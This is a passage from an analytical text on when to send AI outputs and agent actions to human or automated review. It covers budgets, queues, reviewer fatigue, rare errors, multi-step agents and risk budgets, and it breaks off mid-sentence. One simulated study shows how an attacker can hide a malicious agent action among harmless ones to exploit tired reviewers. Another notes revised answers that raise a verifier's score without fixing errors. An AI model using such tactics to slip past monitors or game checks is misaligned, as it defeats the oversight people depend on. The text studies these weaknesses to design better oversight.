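With unlimited time, reviewers would check 4,000 queries, for a gain of 200,000. With time for only 1,000 reviews, a quarter as many, the gain is 140,000, or 70% of that total. At this limit, the next review would go to a query with a 10% risk, so the cut-off is 10%. The value of that extra review, μ, is 60, which makes the effective cost of a review 80. An extra review is worth only 12 once the limit passes 1,500, and nothing beyond 4,000.

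No cut-off alone uses exactly 1,000 reviews here. Reviewing every query above 10% takes 500 reviews, and including those at exactly 10% takes 1,500. The organisation can send each query at exactly 10% to review with probability one half. Any 500 of these queries would give the same expected gain, but a random draw works without knowing the day's total in advance. The random draw meets the limit only on average, with a typical deviation of about 16 reviews a day. If the limit is strict, the organisation can collect the day's queries first and fill the remaining places from those at exactly 10%.

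A budget can also change the form of the best rule. In the earlier example with gross benefits of 10, 60 and 40, a cut-off was optimal at a review cost of 20. With one query at each score and time for only one review, it is best to review the medium-score query, but any cut-off that includes it also includes the high-score query. As with changes in the review cost, a cut-off is guaranteed to be optimal under every budget only if the gross benefit never falls as the score rises.

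### Value per minute

If query i takes t_i minutes to review and the limit is on minutes, μ becomes the threshold for value per minute. A query is then reviewed when v_i exceeds μt_i, which means ranking queries by v_i/t_i. A query worth 20 that takes 4 minutes yields 5 per minute, so it comes before one worth 30 that takes 10 minutes, which yields 3 per minute. An hour spent on queries of the shorter kind gains 300, compared with 180 for the longer kind.

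The ranking can go wrong at the end of a shift, because reviewers can't usefully do part of a review. If 10 minutes remain and one query of each kind is waiting, the longer review is the better choice. Following the ranking never loses more than the value of the first review that doesn't fit, which is small compared with the value of a whole day's reviews.

Differences in review time are a bigger problem for a cut-off on risk. Reviewing a query with a 10% risk is worth 60, or 15 per minute if the review takes 4 minutes. Reviewing a query with a 30% risk is worth 220, but that is only 11 per minute if the review takes 20 minutes. When reviewers' time is worth 12 per minute, the organisation should review the first query and skip the second, even though the second has three times the risk. This can happen wherever the riskiest queries are long and complicated.

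### A cut-off that moves with the queue

Queries arrive unevenly, so the cost of reviewing one changes during the day. Suppose each review takes 5 minutes and each minute of waiting costs 2. A query behind six others waits 30 minutes, which adds 60 to the review cost of 20. The cut-off then rises from 2.5% to 10%, and counting the delay to queries that arrive later would raise it further.

Many organisations ignore reviewers' limited time. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes fixed thresholds as the typical way for online platforms to decide which posts to remove and which to send to reviewers. In the paper's model, the wait for a reviewer depends on which posts the platform sends and the order in which reviewers take them.

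*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) studies how the cut-off should depend on q, the number of tasks waiting for or under review, and θ, the machine's current reliability, which switches at random between a normal regime and worse ones. Tasks arrive at random at a constant average rate, each with a risk score s. Leaving a task to the machine has an expected cost C(s, θ), which rises with the score and never falls as reliability gets worse. It also rises at least as steeply with the score in worse regimes. Sending a task to a person costs a fixed fee c, plus a delay cost that grows at least in proportion to the backlog. The paper assumes that the controller knows q, θ and s exactly and that reviewers make no mistakes.

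Let V(q, θ) be the lowest expected future cost from a given state. Review is the better choice when

C(s, θ) ≥ c + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)

The difference between the two V terms is the shadow price of capacity. C rises with s and the right-hand side doesn't depend on s, so single crossing holds. The best rule for each combination of backlog and reliability is therefore a cut-off.

Wang and Rachev also prove that the cut-off never falls as the backlog grows, because each additional task in the queue adds at least as much future cost as the one before. One step of their proof assumes that the minimum of two convex functions is convex, which is false in general, but the step can be repaired. The marginal costs of backlog form a rising sequence. For a task of given risk, the choice between machine and reviewer removes the first number from this sequence and inserts a new one in order, so the sequence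 still rises.

Worse reliability increases the loss from the machine's errors, which lowers the cut-off, but it also leads to more reviews in the near future, which raises the value of capacity and so raises the cut-off. Wang and Rachev prove that the cut-off never rises if the first effect is always at least as large as the second. This condition is strict, and it is hard to check because it involves V, the solution of the model. In their simulation, worse reliability adds nothing to the machine's loss at a score of zero, so the condition holds only if worse reliability never raises the value of capacity. Their computed cut-off still falls when reliability worsens, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

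The last theorem concerns safety limits that require people to review some tasks. If the average number of these tasks is below what reviewers can handle, a safe policy with a finite queue exists. If it is above, either the queue grows without bound or the organisation breaks its own limit. Suppose 10 tasks arrive each minute and reviewers can handle 6. The safety limit requires review of 4 of the 10 in normal times and 9 in bad periods, which make up a fifth of the time. The average is 5 a minute, so a safe policy can keep the queue finite, although the backlog grows by 3 a minute in every bad period.

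A fixed cut-off is therefore too high when reviewers are idle and too low when they are overloaded. How much this adds to costs is less clear. Wang and Rachev report a cost of 26 per minute for their best policy and 58 for a fixed cut-off, a saving of 55%. But the average queue of 0.22 tasks under the fixed cut-off implies that it sent only about 3% of tasks to review, so the reviewers had almost nothing to do. With their parameters, the standard formula for a queue with five reviewers gives a cost of about 22 per minute for a fixed cut-off of 0.28 (9 in fees, 10 in errors and 3 in delay). The best policy can't cost more than a fixed cut-off, so the reported saving is unreliable. The paper also gives the reviewers' total capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, when five people at 1.2 each can handle 6, but the theorems don't depend on any of these numbers.

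### Varying the depth of review

Reviewers can also respond to pressure by spending less time on each result. In *Queue & AI*, they choose how many hours t to spend on a draft with risk r, and each hour of checking removes a constant share of the remaining risk. If w is the price of a reviewer's hour, including the delay to other tasks, they minimise

wt + rLe^(−κt)

where κ measures how effective checking is. The best choice is t = (1/κ) ln(κLr/w) when r is above w/(κL), and no review otherwise. This is a cut-off on risk, with longer reviews further above it.

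Under this rule, every reviewed draft ends up with the same remaining risk, w/(κL), which equals the cut-off. Lonkar assumed such a constant, but here it follows from reviewers' choices and rises when they are busy.

The value of reviewer time, w, depends on the queue, and the queue depends on how long people spend reviewing. *Queue & AI* solves for a value of w consistent with both. In a numerical example, making high-risk drafts more common while keeping the arrival rate the same raised the cut-off from 10.6% to 32.9%. The review time for a draft with a 50% risk fell from about 46 minutes to 13. In this model, reviewers are right to check less carefully when more drafts are wrong, because their time has become more valuable elsewhere.

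Under the model's assumptions, the first minutes of a review catch the most errors. *Counting the Bandages* tested this on a language model checking drafts that each contained a planted error in one of nine figures. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup caught the most because the language model often guessed correctly where the error was. Later lookups added 8 or 9 percentage points each. One lookup on each of nine equally risky drafts would therefore catch almost three times as many errors as nine lookups on one draft. When time is short, a brief look at many results can be better than a full check of a few, at least for a reviewer who knows where to look.

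### An automated judge before the reviewers

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, take a different approach to scarce reviewer time. In their workflow, people must approve every output before release, but an automated judge can screen outputs first and send bad ones back to the AI workers to redo. The judge sometimes passes bad outputs, and when it rejects a correct one, it wastes the AI workers' time.

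For a numerical case, let the AI workers produce up to 100 outputs an hour, 30% of them wrong, and let the judge screen up to 50. It rejects 10% of correct outputs and passes 20% of wrong ones. Of the outputs it passes on to reviewers, 91% are correct, compared with 70% of unscreened outputs. When there is always more work waiting, Lin and Zhang's formulas give four ranges:

| Outputs reviewers can handle per hour | Best use of the judge |
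|---|---|
| Up to 34.5 | Screen every output |
| 34.5 to 84.5 | Screen 50 an hour and send the rest straight to reviewers |
| 84.5 to 100 | Screen fewer than 50, leaving the judge partly idle |
| Above 100 | Screen nothing |

If reviewers can handle 30 outputs an hour, screening raises the number of approved outputs from 21 to about 27 an hour. If they can handle 95, the AI workers are the bottleneck. Running the judge at full capacity then gives 66.5 approved outputs an hour, no more than using no judge, while having it screen about 16 outputs an hour gives 68.9.

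Which tasks should go to the judge first also depends on whether reviewers or AI workers are scarce. Tasks with a strict judge should go first when reviewers are scarce, because few bad outputs get through, while tasks with a lenient judge should go first when AI workers are scarce, because they create less rework. A single risk score therefore can't determine the order. Lin and Zhang assume that reviewers find every remaining error, no matter how many outputs they have seen or how rare errors have become.

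### Reviewers whose catch rate depends on workload

When staff time is fixed, reviewing more results can catch fewer errors. For example, if a batch has 30 wrong results and the 50 highest scores contain 20 of them, reviewers with enough time for each result might catch 90% of the 20, or 18. The 500 highest scores contain 29 wrong results, but the same staff would have a tenth of the time for each review and might catch only 50%, or 14.5.

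Deciding on each query separately now gives the wrong answer. If a review costs 10 and an error costs 1,000, the extra 450 reviews cost 4,500 and 3.5 more errors get through, for a total loss of 8,000. Yet each of those reviews seems to be worth 8 on average if judged separately at the 90% catch rate, or 3,600 in total.

A cut-off is still the best kind of rule in this example; only its level changes. If the catch rate d(n) depends on nothing but the number of reviews n, then for any given n the organisation prevents the most loss by reviewing the n riskiest queries. Adding one more query with risk r changes the total gain by

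d(n + 1)rL − c − [d(n) − d(n + 1)]LR

where R is the sum of the risks of the queries already under review. The last term is the harm that the new review does to the others. If the catch rate falls in a straight line from 90% at 50 reviews to 50% at 500, this harm is about 18 for the first review after the 50th. With a review cost of 20, it raises the cut-off from 2.2% to 4.2%.

If the decline comes from tiredness during a shift, reviewers can start with the riskiest results. Extra reviews at the end of the list then can't reduce the number of errors caught, because they don't affect the reviews already done. This doesn't work when each result needs an answer as soon as it arrives.

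Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a reviewer whose accuracy depends on the number of cases handled so far in the session. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to nearly 100% as the reviewer warms up, and then declines towards 70%. Whether to send a case to the reviewer depends on both the case and this running count. Because tiredness affects all cases equally in the model, the best rule at each moment is still a cut-off on the machine's chance of error. The cut-off now also takes into account how reviewing the case would affect the reviewer's later accuracy. During the warm-up, reviewing a case can improve later accuracy, which lowers the cut-off.

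Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to make these decisions within a limit on the reviewer's workload. It was more accurate than earlier methods on four sets of images, and it also worked with fatigue patterns not included in its training. However, the study used simulated reviewers, with the kind of fatigue curves the method was built to handle.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) estimates the reviewer's current reliability from recent right and wrong answers instead of assuming a curve. In its model, the reviewer's accuracy changes over time regardless of what the system sends for review, so the system can still decide each query separately, using a cut-off that changes during the day. Zhang and colleagues' model doesn't allow this, because earlier reviews affect later ones that day.

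Evidence on how workload affects human reviewers is limited. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly identified, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. This rise in false alarms is more relevant to the spoiling rate than to the catch rate, and time of day is only a rough proxy for workload. In data on people labelling everyday photographs, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

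### A simulated limit on oversight

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that run commands and edit files. Turan labelled 125 proposed actions, chosen to include many hard cases: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and actions at or above a threshold went to a reviewer. The scores separated the actions poorly. A threshold low enough to catch every dangerous action also sent nearly every safe one to review.

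The labels are open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Agreement between the three roles was only moderate (0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement), and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one.

The scores were measured, but a formula sets how fatigue affects the reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

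| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing about two-thirds of the actions was better than reviewing all of them. The best share, 64%, still meant 80 reviews, far more than the 10 or 25 the reviewer could do without tiring. Because the scores were so poor, skipping more actions would have let too many dangerous ones through.

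An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the threshold sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer who tires after reviewing 25. When the threshold sent 26% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack began to succeed only after about 100 harmless actions.

Turan states that safety rises and falls in the simulation because reliability is assumed to decline, and that this is not a finding about people. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, so the true figures for missed dangers could be higher. The simulation compared only different thresholds, so it provides evidence about where to set a cut-off but doesn't test whether another kind of rule would be better.

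### When errors are rare

A lower cut-off also makes errors rarer among the results that people see. In the example with 30 errors, 40% of the 50 highest-scoring results were wrong, but only 5.8% of the 500 highest-scoring were. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

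A second opinion may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed such cells, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven people missed more. Voting corrects errors only when most people are right, and here they shared a bias.

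The bias seems to lie mainly in people's willingness to report an error. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items changes little. They therefore miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. In review, this means that both the catch rate and the spoiling rate fall. If rarity lowers the catch rate from 80% to 60% and the spoiling rate from 2% to 0.5%, the break-even risk drops from 4.9% to 4.1%. Most results near the cut-off are correct, so the reduction in spoiling can matter more than the additional missed errors.

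The rarity of errors alone is no reason to abandon a cut-off, as long as reviewers catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common among the results they review. For any number of reviews, choosing the riskiest queries maximizes both the number and the share of errors under review. The exception would be reviewers who respond to frequent errors by rejecting so many correct results that the added harm outweighs the benefit of catching more errors. The level of the cut-off does need to change, and the treatment of the riskiest results may need to change too. Blocking them, or sending them to an automated judge first, leaves reviewers with fewer errors to find. In the numerical example for Lin and Zhang's model, the judge lowers the share of wrong outputs from 30% to 9%.

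An organisation can also change what reviewers experience without changing the cut-off. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Some participants got feedback on practice images with the same share, and others on a set with a 50% share. The balanced practice images reduced misses but increased false alarms. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also reduced misses, and correcting those probabilities afterwards improved accuracy further.

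Simply adding known targets is a less certain remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each image. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter sessions may help more than changing the mix of cases. Most of this research concerns searching images, so it may not apply to checking written answers or code.

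The software's settings can also affect how many of its errors reviewers catch. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked people to find false matches made by commercial face-recognition software. Reviewers found some of them, but their success varied with the software. They also did worse when the software used a stricter security threshold, probably because only the most similar-looking pairs of different people pass a strict threshold. An organisation that changes this setting therefore has to measure its reviewers' catch rate again.

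## Tasks with several steps and linked losses

Until now the organisation has made one decision about each query, after the system has produced its result. An AI agent may work through dozens of steps and can hand the task over at any of them. Each extra step uses resources but gives new evidence about whether the agent will succeed.

### A cut-off at every step

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) models a small language model that can pass its task to a larger one partway through an answer. The larger model acts as the reviewer, a role a person could also fill at a different cost. Let B_t be the probability, given the evidence up to step t, that the small model's finished answer will be right. Each further step costs κ, handing over costs γ, and a wrong final answer costs L. The larger model is right with probability q, so the expected cost of handing over is γ + (1 − q)L, regardless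 of B_t.

At the last step, T, the small model can either hand over or submit its answer. Submitting has an expected loss of (1 − B_T)L, and the model should hand over if B_T is at most q − γ/L. At earlier steps, the expected loss from continuing is κ plus the expected loss from acting optimally from the next step on. This second term depends on the possible values of B at that next step.

Shaikh proves that a higher belief today makes higher beliefs tomorrow more likely. Suppose a step looks good with probability 0.8 if the answer will turn out right and 0.4 if it will turn out wrong:

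| Belief today | Chance that the next step looks good | Belief after a good step | Belief after a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 72% | 0.89 | 0.57 |

Starting from 0.80, a good step is more likely, and either kind of step leads to a higher belief than it would from 0.50.

We can derive the cut-offs by working backwards from the last step, where the lowest achievable loss never rises as the belief rises. If this holds at one step, the lemma implies that it also holds for the loss from continuing at the step before, because a higher belief now makes higher beliefs at the next step more likely, and those bring lower losses. The loss from handing over stays constant as the belief changes. So if continuing has the lower loss at some belief, it also has the lower loss at every higher belief. This is single crossing again, and it gives each step its own cut-off.

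The raw evidence doesn't need a monotone likelihood ratio, because B_t is already a probability, like a score the organisation has relabelled with its posterior risk. The proof does assume that the larger model's errors are unrelated to the small one's, as does the result of Charalampakos and colleagues on chains of models.

### Cut-offs that rise or fall

Shaikh claimed in an earlier draft that the cut-off always rises from step to step, but retracted this after finding a counterexample. The expected loss from the remaining steps is a reason to hand over early, while the prospect of better evidence is a reason to wait.

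Suppose an error carries a loss of 1, handing over an expected loss of 0.25, and each step a loss of 0.05. If the steps provide no evidence, the cut-offs in a three-step task are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. They fall because fewer steps remain to add to the loss. Now suppose the last step will reveal whether the answer is right. Just before that step, the small model should hand over only if its estimated probability of being right is below 0.20, because it can take the step for a loss of 0.05 and then hand over only if the answer is wrong. After the step, the cut-off rises to 0.75.

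Shaikh's simulation has 40 steps and informative evidence. With a penalty of 0.002 per step, the cut-off rises slowly from 0.02 to 0.08, then jumps to 0.75 at the last step. With a penalty of 0.02, the cut-off is about 1 for the first 20 steps, drops to about 0.20 near step 37 and climbs to 0.30 by step 39. A cut-off of 1 means the model hands over regardless of its belief, so under this schedule it would hand over at once and never reach the later cut-offs.

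A simpler rule compares handing over now with finishing alone and ignores the option of handing over later. At the lower step cost, it handed over 68% of tasks, most at the first step, and 93.4% of final answers were right. The full calculation handed over 40%, got 96.0% of final answers right and used less computation. These results come from a simulation in which the model of the evidence was correct by construction. When Shaikh mixed in failures that looked exactly like successes, both accuracy and the number of handovers fell. A first test on two real coding models used one constant cut-off, so it did not evaluate a changing schedule.

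### Asking a person with limited attention

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that share one human supervisor. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. It can search old records or ask the supervisor, who is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. While it waits for an answer, the agent can keep searching or do work that doesn't depend on the answer.

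For a single agent with no other work left, the best policy has two cut-offs on the number of failed searches. One determines when to ask, and the other when to stop searching while the question waits. In one example, where the supervisor is available half the time, an agent with a waiting question should stop after five failed searches. By the same formula, it should stop after seven if the supervisor is available only a tenth of the time.

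The decision also depends on the work that remains. Suppose each period of delay adds a loss of 1, each search adds 0.1, submitting a question adds 1 and answering it adds 1. The supervisor is available half the time. The records have a 50% chance of containing the information, and if they do, one search finds it.

| Other work left | Expected cost if the agent searches first | Expected cost if it asks first |
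|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search first, since half of the time this avoids a question. If it has other work left, it should ask at once. When the supervisor is available, the agent can do that work while it waits for the answer, whereas searching would delay it. When the supervisor is not available, the agent searches anyway. Asking at once raises the chance that the supervisor has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent is equally uncertain in both cases.

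The supervisor's availability can also reverse the decision. Suppose the agent has no other work and there is a 45% chance that the records contain the information. The agent should search first if the supervisor is always available. If the supervisor is available in only one period out of ten, it should ask at once, because the wait will probably be long and the agent can search in the meantime. A cut-off based on uncertainty alone would give the same decision in all these cases.

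When several questions are waiting, Wang and colleagues prove that no score computed from each task separately can always put them in the right order. In their example, delay costs 4 per period for task A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. A search has a 75% chance of success for A, 10% for B and 0% for C. The supervisor is always available, and questions and searches have low costs. If only A and B are waiting, the supervisor should answer A first, for a total cost of 6.10, against 6.14 for answering B first. If C is also waiting, answering B first is better, at 7.36 against 7.65. A search will probably answer A while the supervisor deals with B, leaving the supervisor free for C. Answering A first would usually leave both B and C waiting.

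A single shadow price was enough to account for scarce time when the budget of reviews was fixed, but here the value of the supervisor's time depends on which other tasks might resolve themselves. Wang and colleagues approximate this value by calculating how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, the method's losses were on average 0.07% higher than those of the best possible policy, and 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules for when to ask.

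### Repeated attempts and a stricter cut-off

Many systems let a model revise its answer until an automated verifier accepts it. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a rule that releases the first answer whose verifier score reaches a cut-off. If no answer passes within a set number of attempts, a person takes over. Raising the cut-off never increases the share of tasks released without a person, but it can increase the error rate among those tasks.

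Their proof uses three tasks with three attempts each. For every task, the first and third answers are right and the second is wrong. The scores, in order of attempt, are 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for task 1; 0, 2/3 and 1 for task 2; and 0, 0 and 1 for task 3.

| Cut-off | Task 1 releases | Task 2 releases | Task 3 releases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | First answer | Second answer (wrong) | Third answer | 1/3 |
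| 1/2 | Second answer (wrong) | Second answer (wrong) | Third answer | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | Third answer | Third answer | Third answer | 0 |

A stricter cut-off only removes answers when there is a single attempt, but with repeated attempts it also replaces them. For task 1, raising the cut-off from 1/4 to 1/2 rejects a correct answer and releases a wrong one instead.

The verifier in this example gives wrong answers a higher score than some right ones, but a stricter cut-off can raise the error rate even with a sensible score. Suppose 40 of 100 first answers score 1.0 and 5% of these are wrong, while the other 60 score 0.9 and 10% of them are wrong. A cut-off of 0.9 releases all 100 answers, 8 of them wrong. A cut-off of 1.0 sends 60 answers back for revision. If every revised answer scores 1.0 but 20% are wrong, because the revisions raised the score without fixing the problem, 14 of the released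 answers are wrong. The errors increase because a score of 1.0 implies a higher risk after revision than on the first attempt. If a score meant the same risk on every attempt, and higher scores always meant lower risk, a stricter cut-off could not raise the error rate.

Cho and Sun found such a difference between attempts on 1,476 hard questions about financial reports. At a cut-off of 0.90, 13.5% of the answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first passed on a later attempt. Stricter cut-offs still had lower error rates, so the reversal remains possible but did not occur in their results.

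Allowing a second attempt raised the error rate from 13.5% to 14.4% at a cut-off of 0.90. At a cut-off of 1.00, allowing ten attempts instead of one lowered it from 6.3% to 1.5%, although the 6.3% is only two wrong answers out of 32. The release decision should therefore depend on the attempt number as well as the score, or the organisation should measure the error rate for each combination of cut-off and attempt limit.

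### Flaws shared between queries

All these decisions become harder when the loss on one query depends on what happens to another. Suppose nine near-identical queries use the same template, which has a 10% chance of containing a flaw. If it does, all nine results are wrong. A tenth query has an independent 5% risk of error. Each error causes a loss of 1,000, there is time for two reviews, and a reviewer who finds the flaw fixes it in all nine queries.

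If reviewers never miss an error, reviewing two of the nine prevents an expected loss of 900, all of it through the first review. Reviewing one of the nine and the tenth prevents 950. No cut-off on individual risk selects this pair, because any cut-off low enough to include the tenth query also includes the other nine. Even with unlimited reviews at 20 each, a cut-off would send all ten queries to review, for a net gain of 750, while reviewing only the pair gains 910.

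The organisation can use a cut-off again if it treats the nine queries as one query with an error cost of 9,000. The expected loss is then 900 for the group and 50 for the tenth query, and each warrants one review. To group queries this way, the organisation must know which ones share a cause, and it can't learn that from a separate risk score for each query.

The best pair changes if reviewers can miss the flaw. With a catch rate of 0.8, reviewing the tenth query prevents a loss of 40. A second review of the template prevents a loss of 144 if the two reviewers' misses are independent, so it is the better choice. But reviewers often miss things for the same reason. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses a standard model of common-cause failure, in which the chance that two checkers both miss a fault rises from p² to p as the correlation between their misses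 rises from 0 to 1. Here p, the chance that one reviewer misses the flaw, is 0.2, and a second review of the template prevents less loss than reviewing the tenth query once the correlation exceeds about 0.72.

The best query to review next can also depend on what earlier reviews found. Suppose reviewers never miss an error but can correct only the query in front of them. Choosing two of the nine in advance prevents an expected loss of 200. Reviewing one of the nine first, then using the result to choose the second, prevents an expected loss of 245. If the first query has the flaw, the second review should go to another of the nine, which is now certain to be wrong. Otherwise it should go to the tenth query.

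A shared flaw makes a second review less valuable, but when a task succeeds only if every part is right, reviewing one part makes reviewing another more valuable. Suppose a task worth 1,000 has two parts, each independently wrong half the time, and a review costs 300 and always fixes any error in one part. The expected value is 250 with no review. Reviewing one part raises it to 500, a gain of 250, which is less than the review costs. Reviewing both raises it to 1,000, a gain of 750 for a cost of 600. Neither review seems worthwhile when judged alone, but together they produce a net gain of 150.

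*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) examines workflows of this type in which experts have time for one review per period. In these workflows, each review also gives the expert practice and improves the AI through feedback, so the review that helps most today may not be the best one over time.

### Errors that spread through later steps

An error early in a task can spoil all the work that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models this for agents that operate software on a user's behalf. In a preliminary study with eight people, users who found a mistake at the end went back through the history to locate it, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. The model places checks to minimise the expected total time.

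A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 30 steps of one minute each, and each step goes wrong with probability 2%. A check also takes one minute and finds any earlier error, after which the agent repeats everything from the faulty step on. Ignoring errors during the repeat, the expected extra time is:

| When the user checks | Time spent checking | Expected time repeating steps | Total |
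|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Every 10 steps | 3 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Every step | 30 | 0.6 | 30.6 |

Every step has the same risk, so a cut-off on that risk would trigger a check at every step or at none. The value of a check depends on the probability that something has gone wrong since the last one, and on how much further work an undetected error would spoil. Because an early error can spoil more work, a risk of 1% at the first step can matter more than a risk of 10% at the last. If nobody checks until the end, the 1% risk leads to an average of 0.3 minutes of repeated work, and the 10% risk to 0.1 minutes.

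Zhou and colleagues compared their intermediate checks with a single check at the end, with 48 people supervising agents and repairing the agents' mistakes. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. Time is the right measure when people can undo and repeat a step, but it is of little use for judging checks on actions such as payments or deletions, where an early check may be the only chance to prevent the loss.

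### Limits on total risk

For irreversible actions, an organisation may want to keep the chance of any serious loss below a limit, instead of minimising the expected loss. A cut-off on each action can't guarantee this. If 100 independent actions each have a 0.1% chance of causing a serious loss, a cut-off of 0.2% lets them all through without review, yet the chance of at least one serious loss is 9.5%.

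*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the limit to a running total of risk for agents that can start further agents. Each approved action adds a probability allowance, based only on what is known before the action, and the total can never exceed the limit. This works even when the losses are linked, because the chance that at least one of several losses occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. With a limit of 1%, ten of the 100 actions could go ahead without review.

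Dividing the limit equally between steps is simple, but *CENTRY* (2026) notes that it need not be efficient. With 100 steps and a limit of 1%, each step would get 0.01%. Suppose 98 steps have a risk of 0.001% and two have a risk of 0.4%. The total is just under 0.9%, so every step could go ahead, but equal shares would stop the two riskier ones.

If the organisation knows all the actions in advance, and every review costs the same and removes the action's risk, a cut-off is still the best rule. The organisation reviews the riskiest actions first and stops when the remaining risk is within the limit. When actions arrive one at a time, the cut-off has to depend on how much of the limit remains and how much work is still to come. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore makes the remaining safety budget part of the state that each decision depends on.

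*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a running budget to each step of an agent's work. A step goes ahead if its estimated risk of an extreme loss is below the remaining budget. If the risk equals the budget, the step goes ahead and the work then stops. If the risk is higher, the system rejects the step and looks for an alternative. This keeps the agent within its budget but doesn't by itself reserve any of the budget for more valuable steps later.

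The budget may also have to cover many agents at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates 50 purchasing agents, each of which can place orders of up to $50,000. The company running them accepts at most $250,000 in total exposure. When a price alert makes all the agents want to buy at the same time, every order passes its own check, but the total exposure averages 2.4 times the limit. With ten agents the separate checks are enough, but with 1,000 the exposure reaches 48 times the limit.

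Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a shared balance. Before each order, the system adds to it a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any recovery, and refuses the order if the total would exceed the limit. With this rule, none of the 300 simulated runs with 50 agents went over the limit, but only 14% of the orders prompted by the alert went through. Stopping all purchases once observed losses reached the limit was less reliable. When losses were observed late, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit because the agents had already committed to the orders.

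Limiting the size of the total loss, unlike limiting the chance of any loss, requires information about how the losses are correlated. Suppose ten actions each have a 1% chance of losing 100. The expected total loss is 10 whether or not the losses are linked. If they are independent, the chance of losing 300 or more is about 0.01%, but if they all have the same cause, there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's shared balance can also fail here if it prices each order as if the losses were independent. They leave the pricing of linked losses as the main open problem.

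## When people or systems respond to the cut-off

In the basic model, introducing a cut-off changes neither the queries nor their scores. This assumption is plausible for old invoices that a machine reads from an archive, but less so when the person submitting a query, or the system answering it, can influence the score and has a reason to avoid a review.

### Gathering below the line

For decades, American banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers have split larger sums into deposits just under that amount. Congress made this splitting a crime in 1986. In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. In 2018 the economists Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found that clearly more firms than expected reported revenue just below that limit. The excess was larger in industries whose sales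 leave more of a paper trail. Inspectors have more records to compare in those industries, so a firm gains more by avoiding the unit.

Random error moves scores both up and down, but submitters who respond to the cut-off move them only down, mostly to just below it. Suppose an organisation reviews scores above 2.5%, and 500 queries with an average risk of 2.25% score just below that. Reviewing one of them is worth −2 at the usual costs. If submitters who have learned the cut-off get 200 queries with a risk of 6% into the same group, the group's average risk rises to 3.3% and a review becomes worth +6.6. The organisation can lower the cut-off to include the whole group, but the same submitters can then lower their scores further.

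How far people or systems lower their risk scores depends on how much a false score hurts them. If a large understatement hurts them no more than a small one, they may as well choose a very low score. Cases with the lowest scores can then be riskier than those with middling scores, in which case single crossing fails.

### An inspection game

An inspection game is a model in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Suppose a submitter who understates the risk of a query gains 10 if nobody reviews it and loses 90 if someone does, compared with reporting honestly. If the organisation reviews a random share p of low-score queries, understating brings an expected gain of

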